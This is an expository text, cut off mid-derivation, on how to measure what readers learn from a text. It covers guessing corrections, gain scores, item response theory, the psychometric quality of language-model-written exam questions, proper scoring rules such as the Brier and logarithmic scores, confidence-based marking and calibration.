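If someone gets 14 right and 6 wrong on 20 questions with four options each, the corrected score is 14 − 6/3 = 12. This assumes the person knew 12 answers, guessed the other 8 and got 2 of those right. On a true-or-false test, the corrected score for the same 14 right answers would be 14 − 6 = 8.

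The formula assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, which is often false. Lee and colleagues cite research in which college students answered 44–47% of the questions on the Nelson-Denny Reading Test correctly without its passages, when chance would give 20%. The correction lowers a score of 45% to 45 − 55/4, or about 31%, so students who had never seen the texts would still appear to know almost a third of the answers. The correction removes the effect of blind luck but not of educated guessing. It also doesn't fit readers with a firm misconception, who choose the same wrong answer every time instead of guessing.

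Adding an "I do not know" option helps to separate ignorance from error. Imagine that two groups score the same on a 20-question pre-test and then read different texts:

| Average number of answers | Right | "I do not know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups before reading | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| After text A | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| After text B | 12 | 0 | 8 |

Text A removed two errors and text B added five, but a tester who counted only right answers would rate the texts equally. If the questions are about how to take a medicine, text B may have done more harm than good, because people who know they don't have the answer can ask a pharmacist.

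Readers will choose "I do not know" honestly only if doing so doesn't lower the score they can expect. If wrong answers lose no points, a reader who wants a high score should always guess. If a wrong answer to a four-option question loses a third of a point, a blind guess is worth 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 points on average, the same as "I do not know". But a reader who can rule out one option gains an average of 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a point by guessing. A cautious reader may not guess even when a bolder reader with the same knowledge would, so the score partly measures boldness. It is better to report the numbers of correct, wrong and "I do not know" answers separately than to combine them into one score. Even then, readers can't express partial knowledge, as they could by stating a probability.

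### How much did readers gain?

With a pre-test and a post-test, the simplest measure of improvement is the raw gain, post − pre. The normalised gain also takes account of how much there was left to gain:

normalised gain = (post − pre) / (maximum − pre)

The two measures can rank texts differently. Suppose school pupils read text A, apprentice heating engineers read text B, and both groups take the same 20-question test:

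| | Pre-test | Post-test | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A (pupils) | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6/16 = 0.38 |
| Text B (apprentices) | 15 | 18 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Text A has the higher raw gain, and text B has the higher normalised gain. Raw gain is unfair to text B because the apprentices could gain at most 5 points, so text B would have ranked lower even if all of them had finished with a perfect score. This is a *ceiling effect*, which occurs when readers can learn more than the test can measure.

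A less obvious problem with normalised gain is that it treats learning 60% of what one was missing as an equal achievement for everybody. The apprentices may have been missing only the five hardest points, in which case text B deserves even more credit, or they may have needed only a reminder of things they learned last year. A tester can find out which text would teach the same person more by assigning readers to texts at random, but not by choosing between the formulas. When both groups start with the same average, the denominators are equal, so raw and normalised gain must put the texts in the same order. If the two measures disagree, the groups had different starting averages, and the tester should address that before choosing a formula.

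The correction for guessing does not affect normalised gain if everyone answers every question. On a test with four options per question, it increases both the gain and the room for improvement by a third, so their ratio stays the same. For example, a rise from 9 to 14 out of 20 becomes a rise from 5.33 to 12, which is still 45% of the possible gain.

Normalised gain can be extreme or undefined for individuals, though. A reader whose score drops from 19 to 17 out of 20 has a gain of (17 − 19)/1 = −2, and one who started with 20 has no gain score because the denominator is zero. A group's result also depends on whether a study averages the individual gains or calculates the gain from average scores. If one reader goes from 0 to 10 and another from 18 to 20, their individual gains are 0.5 and 1.0, with an average of 0.75. But their average score rises from 9 to 15, a normalised gain of only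 0.55. A study should state which it reports.

### Hard questions and informative ones

Harder questions raise a test's ceiling, but the tester has to know which questions are hard. Testers traditionally measure a question's difficulty by the share of people who answer it correctly, so a high figure means an easy question. A question's *discrimination* is how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. One way to calculate it is to rank everyone by total score, then subtract the share of the bottom 27% who got the question right from the share of the top 27% who did. If 100 people take a test, and 24 of the top 27 get a question right but only 9 of the bottom 27 do, its discrimination is (24 − 9)/27 = 0.56. Test-makers usually want at least 0.2 or 0.3. A negative value means that the weaker group did better, which often suggests that the answer key is wrong.

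These figures depend on who took the test. A question may look easy only because a class was strong. *Item response theory* deals with this by estimating people's abilities and the properties of the questions together. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, used a common version, in which the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

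Here θ is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, P, the chance of a correct answer, is 0.5. If *a* = 2, a person whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a person one unit below has a 12% chance. If *a* = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of which person gave it. In this model, the chance of a correct answer can fall toward zero for weak readers. For multiple-choice questions, testers often add a third parameter that keeps the chance from falling below the success rate of guessing.

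The formula also shows how precisely a test measures a given person. Each question contributes information equal to a²P(1 − P). If the total over all questions is I, the test's reliability for that person is I/(1 + I). A test of ten questions with *a* = 1 has a reliability of 0.71 for someone whose ability matches the questions' difficulty, but only 0.31 for someone three units above it, who will get almost all of them right. A test that suits beginners therefore measures experts only roughly.

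High discrimination is not always desirable in a test of what a text taught. Suppose that before reading, nobody knows that the refrigerant is colder than frosty air, and afterwards everyone does. A question about this has zero discrimination both times, because everyone gives the same answer. A test-maker following the usual rules would delete it, even though no other question could show more clearly that the text worked. Test-makers developed these statistics to rank people, so someone comparing communicators should look first at the difference in the share of right answers between people who read the text and people who didn't. Isley and colleagues, for instance, assigned each student a single ability for a whole semester, which is a reasonable simplification for comparing exam questions but would be useless for measuring what the students learned in that semester.

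### Comprehension tests that disagree

If comprehension were a single skill, people who did well on one good test of it would do well on another. Keenan, Betjemann and Olson (2008), in *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess*, gave four popular tests to 510 children and teenagers in Colorado. In the first, they read a sentence and chose the matching picture. In the second, they supplied a missing word. In the third, they answered multiple-choice questions about short passages, and in the fourth, they retold a longer passage and then answered questions about it.

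Correlations between the five scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement. By comparison, two tests of reading single words correlated at 0.88. The retelling and the questions correlated at only 0.41, even though they covered the same passage. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable tests would also produce low correlations, but they found a more specific cause in the picture test and the missing-word test, which depended heavily on *decoding*, the skill of turning print into words.

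They explain why with imitations of the real questions. In one, a child reads that patients were amazed by a giraffe, then chooses among pictures that show either patients or parents, with either a giraffe or graffiti. A child who reads the words correctly will almost certainly choose the right picture. A missing-word question might say that a painting was too enormous, and that the speaker did not feel like arguing about the ____, where the right answer is "size". A child who can't read "enormous" will sensibly answer "painting" and get no credit for understanding how the sentences connect.

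After Keenan and colleagues accounted for listening comprehension, decoding explained a further 34% of the variation in scores on the picture test and 32% on the missing-word test, but only 3–8% on the other three measures. The highest correlation between tests, 0.70, was between the picture and missing-word tests. Keenan and Betjemann had already found a different problem with the multiple-choice test, an older edition of the Gray Oral Reading Test. People could answer most of its questions at better than chance without reading the passages.

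Because of such disagreements, a child's diagnosis could depend on which test the psychologist has. Keenan and colleagues cite a study that used three tests to identify comprehension problems. At least one test identified 43.5% of the children as having a problem, but all three agreed on only 9.4%.

Even adults who read fluently can get inconsistent results from different comprehension tests. In two earlier studies of average to very skilled readers, Lee and colleagues found correlations of only 0.21 and 0.15 between the comprehension parts of the Nelson-Denny and another standard test, the Wechsler. The Nelson-Denny uses only non-fiction, which people read silently. The Wechsler includes stories and single sentences, some of which people read aloud, and an examiner asks the questions in person. The Wechsler was also unreliable, which accounts for some of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues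 call it a jingle fallacy to assume that two tests measure the same thing because both have "comprehension" in their names.

The type of question can even change which text appears to work better. Danielle McNamara, Walter Kintsch and two colleagues reported in 1996 that students who knew little about a science topic learned more from a coherent text, which spelled out its theme and the links between its sentences. Students who already knew a good deal did better on inference and problem-solving questions after reading the least coherent version. The researchers suggested that the gaps made knowledgeable readers work out the missing links, which strengthened their situation model. This advantage did not appear on literal questions or free recall, which mostly reflect memory for the text itself. Similarly, a heat pump text that never explains why heat enters the refrigerant might lead an engineer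 to work out the reason but confuse a beginner.

A single comprehension score can hide differences in what readers understood. Imagine a test with ten literal and ten inference questions about a machine. Readers of one text average 9 on the literal questions and 3 on the inference questions, while readers of another average 5 and 7. Both groups average 12 out of 20, although the first remembers more of the text and the second is better at reasoning about the machine. Averaging over beginners and experts can also hide a text's opposite effects on the two groups. Testers should therefore report literal and inference scores separately and split the results by pre-test score. Anyone who needs a single number has to decide how much each kind of question should count, which depends on whether the reader is, for example, choosing a heating system or learning to repair one.

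### Questions written by language models

A language model can draft questions on a new topic in seconds. The drafts usually look professional, so the remaining problem is to find out whether they measure how well a person understands the topic.

*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews 14 studies of automated checking for flaws such as a conspicuously long right answer or two defensible answers. In one of these studies, human raters found only 51–65% of the questions they checked from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 free of flaws. Those models are several generations old, but checking the output of newer ones is still difficult. A checking program called SAQUET agreed with human experts on 94% of decisions about whether a question had a particular flaw, but Moore and Diana point out that flaws were so rare in that sample that a program that never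 reported any would have scored 93%. SAQUET matched the experts' full list of flaws for only 38% of questions.

Repairing questions is also risky. In another of the reviewed studies, GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Afterward, 17 had no flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

A more direct check is to have people take the test. In *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), Damor, Gill and colleagues mixed 30 dentistry questions by Claude Sonnet 5 with 30 by experienced teachers and gave them to 100 dental interns. Two outside experts had found all 60 accurate, and ten other reviewers could not tell which were which. Even so, the interns' answers revealed clear differences:

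| | Teachers' questions | Claude's questions |
|---|---|---|
| More than 85% of interns answered correctly | 3 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Discrimination below 0.2 | 2 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| No wrong option attracted at least 5% of interns | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The weakness in Claude's questions was in the wrong options. A good wrong option is one that a person with a particular misunderstanding will choose, like options (a) and (d) in the stuck-valve question. Experts who read Claude's questions saw nothing wrong with them, which suggests that expert review can't replace a trial.

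Other trials give mixed results. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 56% of the AI questions and 26% of the human ones had a discrimination below 0.2, and three AI questions had negative discrimination. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* again found that AI questions were easier, but it found no significant difference in discrimination. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items*, people chose among GPT-4o's drafts and asked for new ones when none was suitable, and the resulting questions were about as difficult as human-written ones.

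The most favourable evidence for AI-written questions comes from the exams by Isley and colleagues. They had a single model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write questions for a particular college course, reject bad ones in a separate step, and pick the ten hardest of at least 20. About 1,200 students in 71 classes took these exams, while 478 students in 20 statistics classes answered questions that experts had written for a standardised test. The AI's questions were slightly easier on average but better distinguished stronger students from weaker ones. The comparison is imperfect because the course subjects differed and the researchers did not assign classes to exams at random. The repeated screening is a plausible reason these questions did better than Claude's unedited ones.

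Screening would be easier if a model could predict how people will do on a question. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked language models to label questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. The best, GPT-4.1, was right 62% of the time, compared with about a third for random labels. Newer models did worse. GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard and 57% of them as easy, and GPT-5.4 recognised fewer than 5% of the hard questions. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a system that can easily answer every question can't identify which ones would be hard for a student. In a related test, asking GPT-5 to take the role of a weak student considerably improved its predictions, but they were still far from accurate.

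Models are even worse at predicting discrimination. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested 42 models on 793 questions from Cambridge English reading exams, using real students' results for comparison. Among questions at the same language level, the typical correlation between the models' direct estimates of discrimination and the true values was 0.01. Treating the models as test-takers and calculating discrimination from their answers raised the correlation to 0.23. Most of that correlation came from differences between strong and weak models. Telling a model to answer like a weaker student did not reliably make it do so.

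New questions therefore still need to be tested on people who have read the text and people who haven't. For a leaflet that a million patients will read, the cost of this trial is trivial. But a chatbot's explanation may have only one reader, and nobody will run a trial for that. An evaluator can instead write and test questions about a topic in advance, then ask many users to learn about that topic from the chatbot, each in their own conversation.

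## What do a reader's probabilities reveal that right answers hide?

Anna, Ben and Clara know nothing about heat pumps. When a tester asks how likely it is that a heat pump can draw heat from outdoor air at −5 °C, all three say 50%. After reading a text on the subject, Anna says 90%, Ben 60% and Clara 10%. Heat pumps can do this, so Anna and Ben would get the same mark on a true-or-false test, even though Anna is now nearly sure and Ben is only slightly more confident than before. Clara's wrong answer would look like an unlucky guess, even though she is now confident of something false.

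Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, trace this loss of detail to the small number of possible responses. A reader can be anywhere between ignorance and certainty, but a four-option question allows only four responses. When the reader picks one, the tester learns only that the reader thinks no other option is more likely.

In the 1960s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American researcher Emir Shuford, among others, proposed asking for a probability on each option instead. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, summarise de Finetti's argument that a tester should find out how much a person knows rather than try to separate knowledge from guessing. It is difficult to mark the probabilities in a way that doesn't tempt people to misstate them.

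### Making honesty pay

The obvious scoring method, awarding the probability itself as points, rewards readers for overstating their confidence. Under this method, a reader who puts 70% on the right answer gets 0.7 points. A reader who is 70% sure that a statement is true expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points for saying so, but 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 points for claiming to be 100% sure. Anyone who works this out will always claim certainty, and the tester will learn no more than from true-or-false answers.

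A *proper scoring rule* scores stated probabilities so that people expect their best score by stating what they believe. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. Rules that look natural can be improper. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of a random draw from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. Suppose people lose points equal to the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for the colour drawn, 0 for the others), added up over the three colours. Whichever colour is drawn, a person who sensibly gives each one a probability of 1/3 loses 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while a person who absurdly gives each one zero loses only 1.

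Squaring the distance solves the problem. The *Brier score*, which meteorologists often use to assess weather forecasts, is a loss, so lower is better. A reader who states the probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)² if the statement is true and *p*² if it is false. To see that this is proper, suppose that the reader believes the probability to be *q*. Their expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

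The last term does not depend on *p*, and the squared term is zero only when *p* = *q*, so readers minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe.

The other common rule is the *logarithmic score*, where the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. The loss is measured in bits, and a reader who gave the right answer 50% loses one bit. A reader who gave it a probability of zero would have an infinite loss, which is unworkable in an exam, so Shuford and Brown did not let anyone state less than 1%. The logarithmic score has an advantage when a question has three or more options, because it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the right one. The Brier score also depends on how the reader divided the remaining probability among the wrong options.

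A tester can add a constant to either score or multiply it by a positive number without making it improper. This helps because people find some versions baffling. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, reports that users of a training app expected points when they leaned towards the right answer, a penalty when they leaned towards the wrong one, and zero for 50%. For a true statement, the formula 1 − 4(1 − *p*)² rescales the Brier score to meet all three expectations.

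### What the three readers learned

Here are the losses before and after reading:

| Reader | Stated probability | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss in bits | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.25 → 0.01 | 1 → 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Ben | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.25 → 0.16 | 1 → 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Clara | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.25 → 0.81 | 1 → 3.32 | −2.32 |

Under both rules, Anna made much more progress than Ben, and Clara is worse off than when she knew nothing. Scoring the probabilities can also change the conclusion about whether the text helped. After reading, the average Brier loss rose from 0.25 to 0.33, and the average logarithmic loss from 1 bit to 1.40, because Clara's loss rose by more than Anna's and Ben's fell combined. Counting right answers would suggest that the text had helped, since two of the three readers were right, while three people guessing blindly would get 1.5 right on average.

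One statement is far too few for a real test. If every statement were true, a text could improve readers' scores just by making them more credulous, so the tester should include about as many false statements as true ones. The tester should also subtract a comparison group's improvement, as with any other pre-test and post-test.

Changes in confidence can make up a large part of what people learn. Leclercq, Jans and colleagues (2000), in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*, describe a student who answered 100 questions on English vocabulary before and after using a language program, rating their confidence in each answer. Counting only right and wrong answers, the student improved on 23 questions, got worse on one and showed no change on the other 76. With confidence included, the student improved on 47 and got worse on four. This is a single student without a comparison group, and part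 of the improvement may be a general rise in confidence, which would count as progress on every question the student already had right.

### Which mistakes matter?

Was the text really harmful on balance, as the averages for Anna, Ben and Clara suggest? That depends on what people do with their beliefs. Suppose each of the three is deciding whether to buy a heat pump. If it works in frost, they will save £1,000 by buying it, and if it doesn't, they will waste £3,000. Buying is worthwhile when

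p × £1,000 > (1 − p) × £3,000

which means when *p* is above 75%. Anna buys. Ben and Clara don't, so they both miss the same £1,000, and Ben's slight progress was worth nothing. But if the decision is only whether to ask an installer for a quote, which might be worth the trouble at anything above 20%, Ben does the same as Anna, and only Clara misses out.

So a single decision depends only on whether the reader's probability is above or below some threshold *t*. Failing to act when the statement is true costs 1 − *t*, and acting when it is false costs *t*, multiplied by the stakes. (For the purchase, *t* is 0.75 and the stakes are £4,000.) Since a tester rarely knows which decisions readers will face, it makes sense to average over all possible thresholds, giving each a weight *w*(*t*) for how often it will come up and how much will be at stake:

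loss if the statement is true = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt

loss if the statement is false = ∫₀ᵖ t w(t) dt

If the weight is 2 everywhere, the integrals equal (1 − *p*)² and *p*², which is the Brier score. If the weight is 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), the first integral is −ln *p*, which is the logarithmic score in a different unit. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is a weighted average of this kind.

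Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which decisions count most. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives great weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Levinstein uses fire insurance to show why small probabilities can matter. A person who thinks their house has a 1% chance of burning down this year will pay much more for a policy than one who thinks the chance is 0.01%. But the logarithmic score goes too far even for insurance, because hardly anyone acts differently on one chance in a million than on one in ten million. A test for a leaflet about the risks of an operation should probably give weight to small probabilities too, whereas most decisions about umbrellas and picnics have thresholds nearer the middle.

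The choice of scoring rule can change which text scores better. Suppose, adapting another of Levinstein's examples, that text A leaves every reader 75% sure of an answer, and they are right three times out of four. Text B makes one reader in five certain of the right answer and leaves the rest at 50%. Text A has the lower, and so better, average Brier loss (0.1875 against 0.2), but text B has the lower average logarithmic loss (0.80 bits against 0.81). Neither rule is mistaken, because text B is more useful to people who must be almost certain before they act, and text A to people who need only a reasonable indication.

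By the same reasoning, the value of a text to a reader is the loss they expect without it minus the loss they expect with it. A reader who is at 50% on the heat pump won't buy one, and so expects to lose £500. Suppose they know that a text will move them to either 90% or 10%, with equal chances, and that either figure will be well founded. At 90% they will buy, with an expected loss of 0.1 × £3,000 = £300. At 10% they won't, with an expected loss of 0.1 × £1,000 = £100. The average is £200, so they should be willing to pay up to £300 for the text. A text that could move them only to 60% or 40% would be worth nothing for this decision, because they wouldn't buy either way.

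If we replace the single decision with a proper scoring rule, the expected improvement in the score is the value of the information averaged over all the decisions the rule takes into account. A sensible person never expects to lose by receiving free information, since they can always ignore it, but they can still lose in practice, as Clara did. A tester who has the answers can average the actual change in score over many readers, and that average will be negative if the text misleads them.

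### Known answers and forecasts

So far the tester has known the answers. A tester can also ask for the probability of a future event, such as a household's electricity use rising by more than half in the winter after it replaces a gas boiler with a heat pump. Both kinds of question are scored by the same rules but test different things.

A question with a known answer tests whether the reader has a true belief about something the tester already knows and the text often states. The tester can score it at once, and Greenberg's app does this for thousands of questions so that users can learn from each result. But a reader may answer correctly by remembering a sentence or looking up the answer, and if the tester's answer is wrong, better-informed readers will get worse scores.

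No text can state the outcome of a future event, so a reader who forecasts it has to combine what they have learned with the particulars of the case, which is closer to what they will do with the knowledge later. A forecast can also expose an error that the tester and the text share. But the tester has to wait for the outcome, and the results are noisy. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a reader who knows this has an expected Brier loss of 0.21, while one who knows nothing and says 50% has an expected loss of 0.25. The tester would need about 84 independent forecasts like this for the expected difference of 0.04 to reach twice its standard error. Much of what decides the outcome, such as the weather in January, will also have nothing to do with the text.

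Forecasts are therefore a poor measure of what one person got from 600 words, and work better for comparing large groups of readers over many events. Because the outcomes of those events don't depend on anyone's answer key, some researchers have also considered using readers' forecasts as a training reward for AI systems.

### Why few teachers use it

In *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, Massengill and Shuford (1966) wrote that researchers in Japan, Europe and the United States had independently found marking schemes under which test-takers could expect their best score by reporting their probabilities honestly. They thought this looked like the beginning of a revolution in mental testing.

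The American military paid for much of the early work, including a programme at the RAND Corporation in the 1970s. Participants answered three-option questions at a computer terminal by choosing a point in a triangle. Each corner stood for certainty in one option, and the centre for complete ignorance. The questions ranged from vocabulary quizzes in *Reader's Digest* to a postgraduate exam in econometrics. Most of the 66 people taking their first test claimed to know more than they did. *Calibration*, or how closely stated confidence matches the share of right answers, has its own measures. Children could use the method too, as the eleven people who took many tests included girls of 9 and 12.

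Shuford and Brown also argued that the scoring would change how students study. In their mathematical model, a student under ordinary marking gets the most points for their effort by learning a tiny amount about each question. Under the logarithmic score, the student does best by studying a question until they are about 89% sure of the answer, and under the Brier score, about 86%. These figures depend on an assumed learning curve, and Shuford and Brown left it to others to test whether real students behave this way.

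Poizner and colleagues ran a better test of the method by controlling what people knew. They gave 507 psychology students a test on obscure subjects such as antique Kentucky rifles, along with fact sheets that allowed each student to rule out one, two, three or four of the five options. A third of the students chose an answer, a third ranked the options and a third gave probabilities. With ordinary marking, the 25-question test would have needed 1.63 times as many questions to be as reliable as it was with probabilities.

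That is a large gain, but ranking the options did almost as well, at 1.52 times, and is much easier to teach. In theory the probabilities should have given perfectly reliable scores, but they fell well short. Leaving out just two students who had clearly misunderstood the system or not cooperated changed the result substantially. Poizner and colleagues also found that marking the probabilities by hand was almost too slow to be practical, but computers have since solved that problem.

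By 1980 the method had mostly faded. Leclercq and colleagues, who wanted to revive it, blame the way researchers had used it:

- Many asked people whether they were "fairly sure" or "strongly sure", words that nobody can check against a success rate.
- Some made up the marks by rule of thumb and unknowingly rewarded exaggeration.
- People got little training, and no feedback on how realistic their confidence was.
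- Researchers treated the total as a better measure of knowledge, when it combines knowledge with the ability to judge one's own knowledge.

The last mistake may explain why studies disagree about the new scores. Leclercq and colleagues report that about half of the studies found them more valid and less reliable than ordinary scores, and the other half found the reverse. A knowledgeable student who overclaims can get the same total as a less knowledgeable one who is careful. Reporting the number of right answers alongside the score solves this problem.

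Confidence marking survived in medical teaching in London, in a simpler form. According to *Confidence Based Marking*, University College London introduced it in 1994 to improve students' study habits. Students choose an answer and one of three levels of certainty:

| Certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best choice if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
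| Middle | 2 | −2 | 67–80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

With a chance *p* of being right, a student expects *p* marks at the low level, 4*p* − 2 at the middle level and 9*p* − 6 at the high level. The low and middle levels give equal expected marks at *p* = 2/3, and the middle and high levels at *p* = 0.8, so these are the thresholds for moving up a level. Anna would choose "true" with high certainty and get 3 marks, Ben would choose "true" with low certainty and get 1, and Clara would choose "false" with high certainty and lose 6. Students can learn the scheme in a minute, but it is proper without being strictly proper, because a student who is 85% sure gives the same response as one who is 99% sure.

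*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports that the college went on to use the scheme in 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. *Dissemination of confidence-based assessment* (Gardner-Medwin, 2003) describes a marked increase in how reliably the scores predicted students' performance. This evidence comes from the scheme's designer, and greater reliability doesn't prove that the scores measure knowledge better, since a habit of overclaiming also carries over from one set of questions to the next. But the exams do show that hundreds of students at a time can use such a scheme when the results count. Moodle, a widely used teaching platform, offers the same marks, as described in its *Using certainty-based marking*. Yet teachers seldom use the method, which *Confidence Based Marking* calls a puzzle given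 how readily students accept it.

### When the reward distorts the answer

A proof that a payment rule rewards honest answers is useful only if people respond to the payment as assumed. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this by telling participants the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then asking them how likely the red urn was. To answer correctly, participants only had to repeat the number.

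Participants could win $8, and their chance of winning was 1 minus their Brier loss. Economists like this arrangement because it should encourage honest answers even from people who dislike risk, who might otherwise state more cautious probabilities than they believe. All the participants heard that honest answers would give them the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 also saw exactly how each answer would affect that chance, and 41.5% of its answers were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that did not see these details. In another group, which learned the details gradually from feedback, the share of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

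False answers in the fully informed group tended towards 50%, and the incentives explain why. If the true chance of red is 80%, a person who reports 80% wins with a probability of 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% instead changes these figures to 91% and 51%. That looks attractive to anyone who forgets that blue is unlikely, and it lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. This matches the proof of the Brier score, in which misstating a probability by 0.1 lowers the chance of winning by 0.1² = 0.01. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false answers to 32.5%, so misunderstanding explained some of them, but not all.

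In a test of understanding, this bias would make good explanations look worse than they are. Readers who had become 90% sure would say 80%, while those still at 50% would have no reason to change their answer. The bias was enough to change a conclusion when Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition. They found, as the original had, that men were more overconfident than women, but only when participants did not see the details of the incentives.

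A tester can truthfully tell readers that honest answers give the best expected score, and offer the formula to anyone who wants it. When Danz and colleagues did this, one person in 60 asked for the formula. This approach seems to conflict with Leclercq and colleagues' advice to train people and give them feedback, and with Shuford and Brown's finding that many people became more realistic as they experienced the scoring. But Shuford and Brown's RAND participants were trying to improve a score over many questions, while those in Danz and colleagues' urn experiment were trying to win single lotteries. Extended practice may suit a year-long course, but it isn't an option for someone who will read one text and answer ten questions.

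Pass marks and prizes cause a more basic problem, because they make dishonesty the best strategy even for someone who understands the scoring perfectly. A proper scoring rule makes honesty best for people who want the highest score on average, but a student who only wants to pass has a different aim.

Shuford and Brown give an example in which a pass mark rewards a student for understating their confidence. The student answers 20 true-or-false questions and is 80% sure of each answer. The scoring is logarithmic, scaled so that 50% earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 1, and passing takes only 0.58 points in total. If the student honestly says 80% each time, a right answer earns 0.68 points and a wrong one loses 1.32, so they need 14 right answers to pass. If they say 60% instead, they gain 0.26 or lose 0.32 and need only 12. They fail about 8.7% of the time if they are honest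 and about 1% of the time if they say 60%. The best probability to state depends only on the pass mark, so it is 60% whether the student is really 70% sure or 95% sure. If all 20 questions look equally hard, we therefore can't learn anything about what the student knows from the probabilities they state.

A prize for the top score has the opposite effect. Finishing last is no worse than finishing second, so contestants gain by exaggerating their confidence and hoping to be lucky. If the prize is for a perfect score, they should claim certainty every time, because any stated doubt makes a perfect score impossible. Ordinary multiple-choice marking largely avoids these problems, since picking the most likely answer to each question is normally also the best way to pass. Teachers are therefore used to adding pass marks and prizes without considering how they affect the answers. When readers give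 probabilities, any reward should rise in proportion to the score. A tester who only wants to know whether a text works doesn't need to offer a reward.

### Accurate belief without understanding

Suppose Ben asks a heating engineer he has good reason to trust, and she tells him that heat pumps work at −5 °C. He now gives that claim a probability of 99%, so his Brier loss is 0.0001. He has learned something true and can make a better decision about buying a heat pump, but he understands no better than before why cold air can warm a house.

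No proper scoring rule can detect where a reader's probability came from, because the score depends only on the stated probability and the truth. Levinstein's analysis treats asking another person like any other way of gathering evidence, and even an unreliable person can provide useful evidence. If Alice knows that Bob is always certain and always wrong, she can become perfectly accurate by believing the opposite of whatever he says.

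The students in the rifle experiment were in much the same position. One fact sheet told them that a rifled bore was one of three unique features of a Kentucky rifle. Only two of the five options included a rifled bore, so the students could correctly rule out the other three and give each of those two 50% without knowing what a rifled bore is. Some of the experiment's "facts" were invented, and the students could still use them to get good scores.

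Asking for probabilities on inferences helps distinguish Anna, who has understood the text, from Ben, who has only his engineer's word that heat pumps work in frost. The engineer didn't tell him whether the outdoor coil would still take in heat if the refrigerant in it were at +2 °C. Ben should therefore give a 50% probability that it would, while Anna can confidently say that it would not. If Ben can ask the engineer, or an AI system on his phone, his score will again be as good as Anna's. The tester then has to prevent him from asking, or accept that the test measures how accurate his beliefs are with help.

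Accurate beliefs held on trust are enough for many purposes. People rely on doctors and engineers so that they don't have to master medicine and engineering, and a householder choosing a heating system mainly needs accurate beliefs about cost and warmth. The difference between trust and understanding appears when the source makes a mistake. For example, a reader who relies on trust will believe a misprinted claim that the refrigerant in the outdoor coil is warmer than the air, while a reader who understands the mechanism can see that it must be wrong.

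## Does the reader know which of their answers to trust?

Suppose two people each hold ten beliefs about heat pumps, eight of them true. One is sure of all ten. The other doubts three, including the two false ones, and so knows which beliefs to check with the installer.

*Calibration* is how closely a reader's stated probabilities match the share of statements that turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated reader gives a probability of 70% to each of a hundred statements, about 70 of them are true. *Resolution* is how well the probabilities separate true statements from false ones. A forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration and no resolution.

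To draw a calibration curve, the tester collects a reader's probabilities for many statements and sorts them into bins, such as 0–20% and 20–40%. For each bin, the tester plots the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of statements that were true on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. An overconfident reader's curve is flatter than the diagonal. For example, only 80% of the statements they called 95% likely might be true, and 20% of those they called 5% likely. A reader who believes things too readily has a curve below the diagonal.

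### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and truth, mixes these two properties, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Suppose a reader gives the same probability *p* to a group of statements, and a share *o* of them are true. By the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper, the average loss in that group is

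(p − o)² + o(1 − o)

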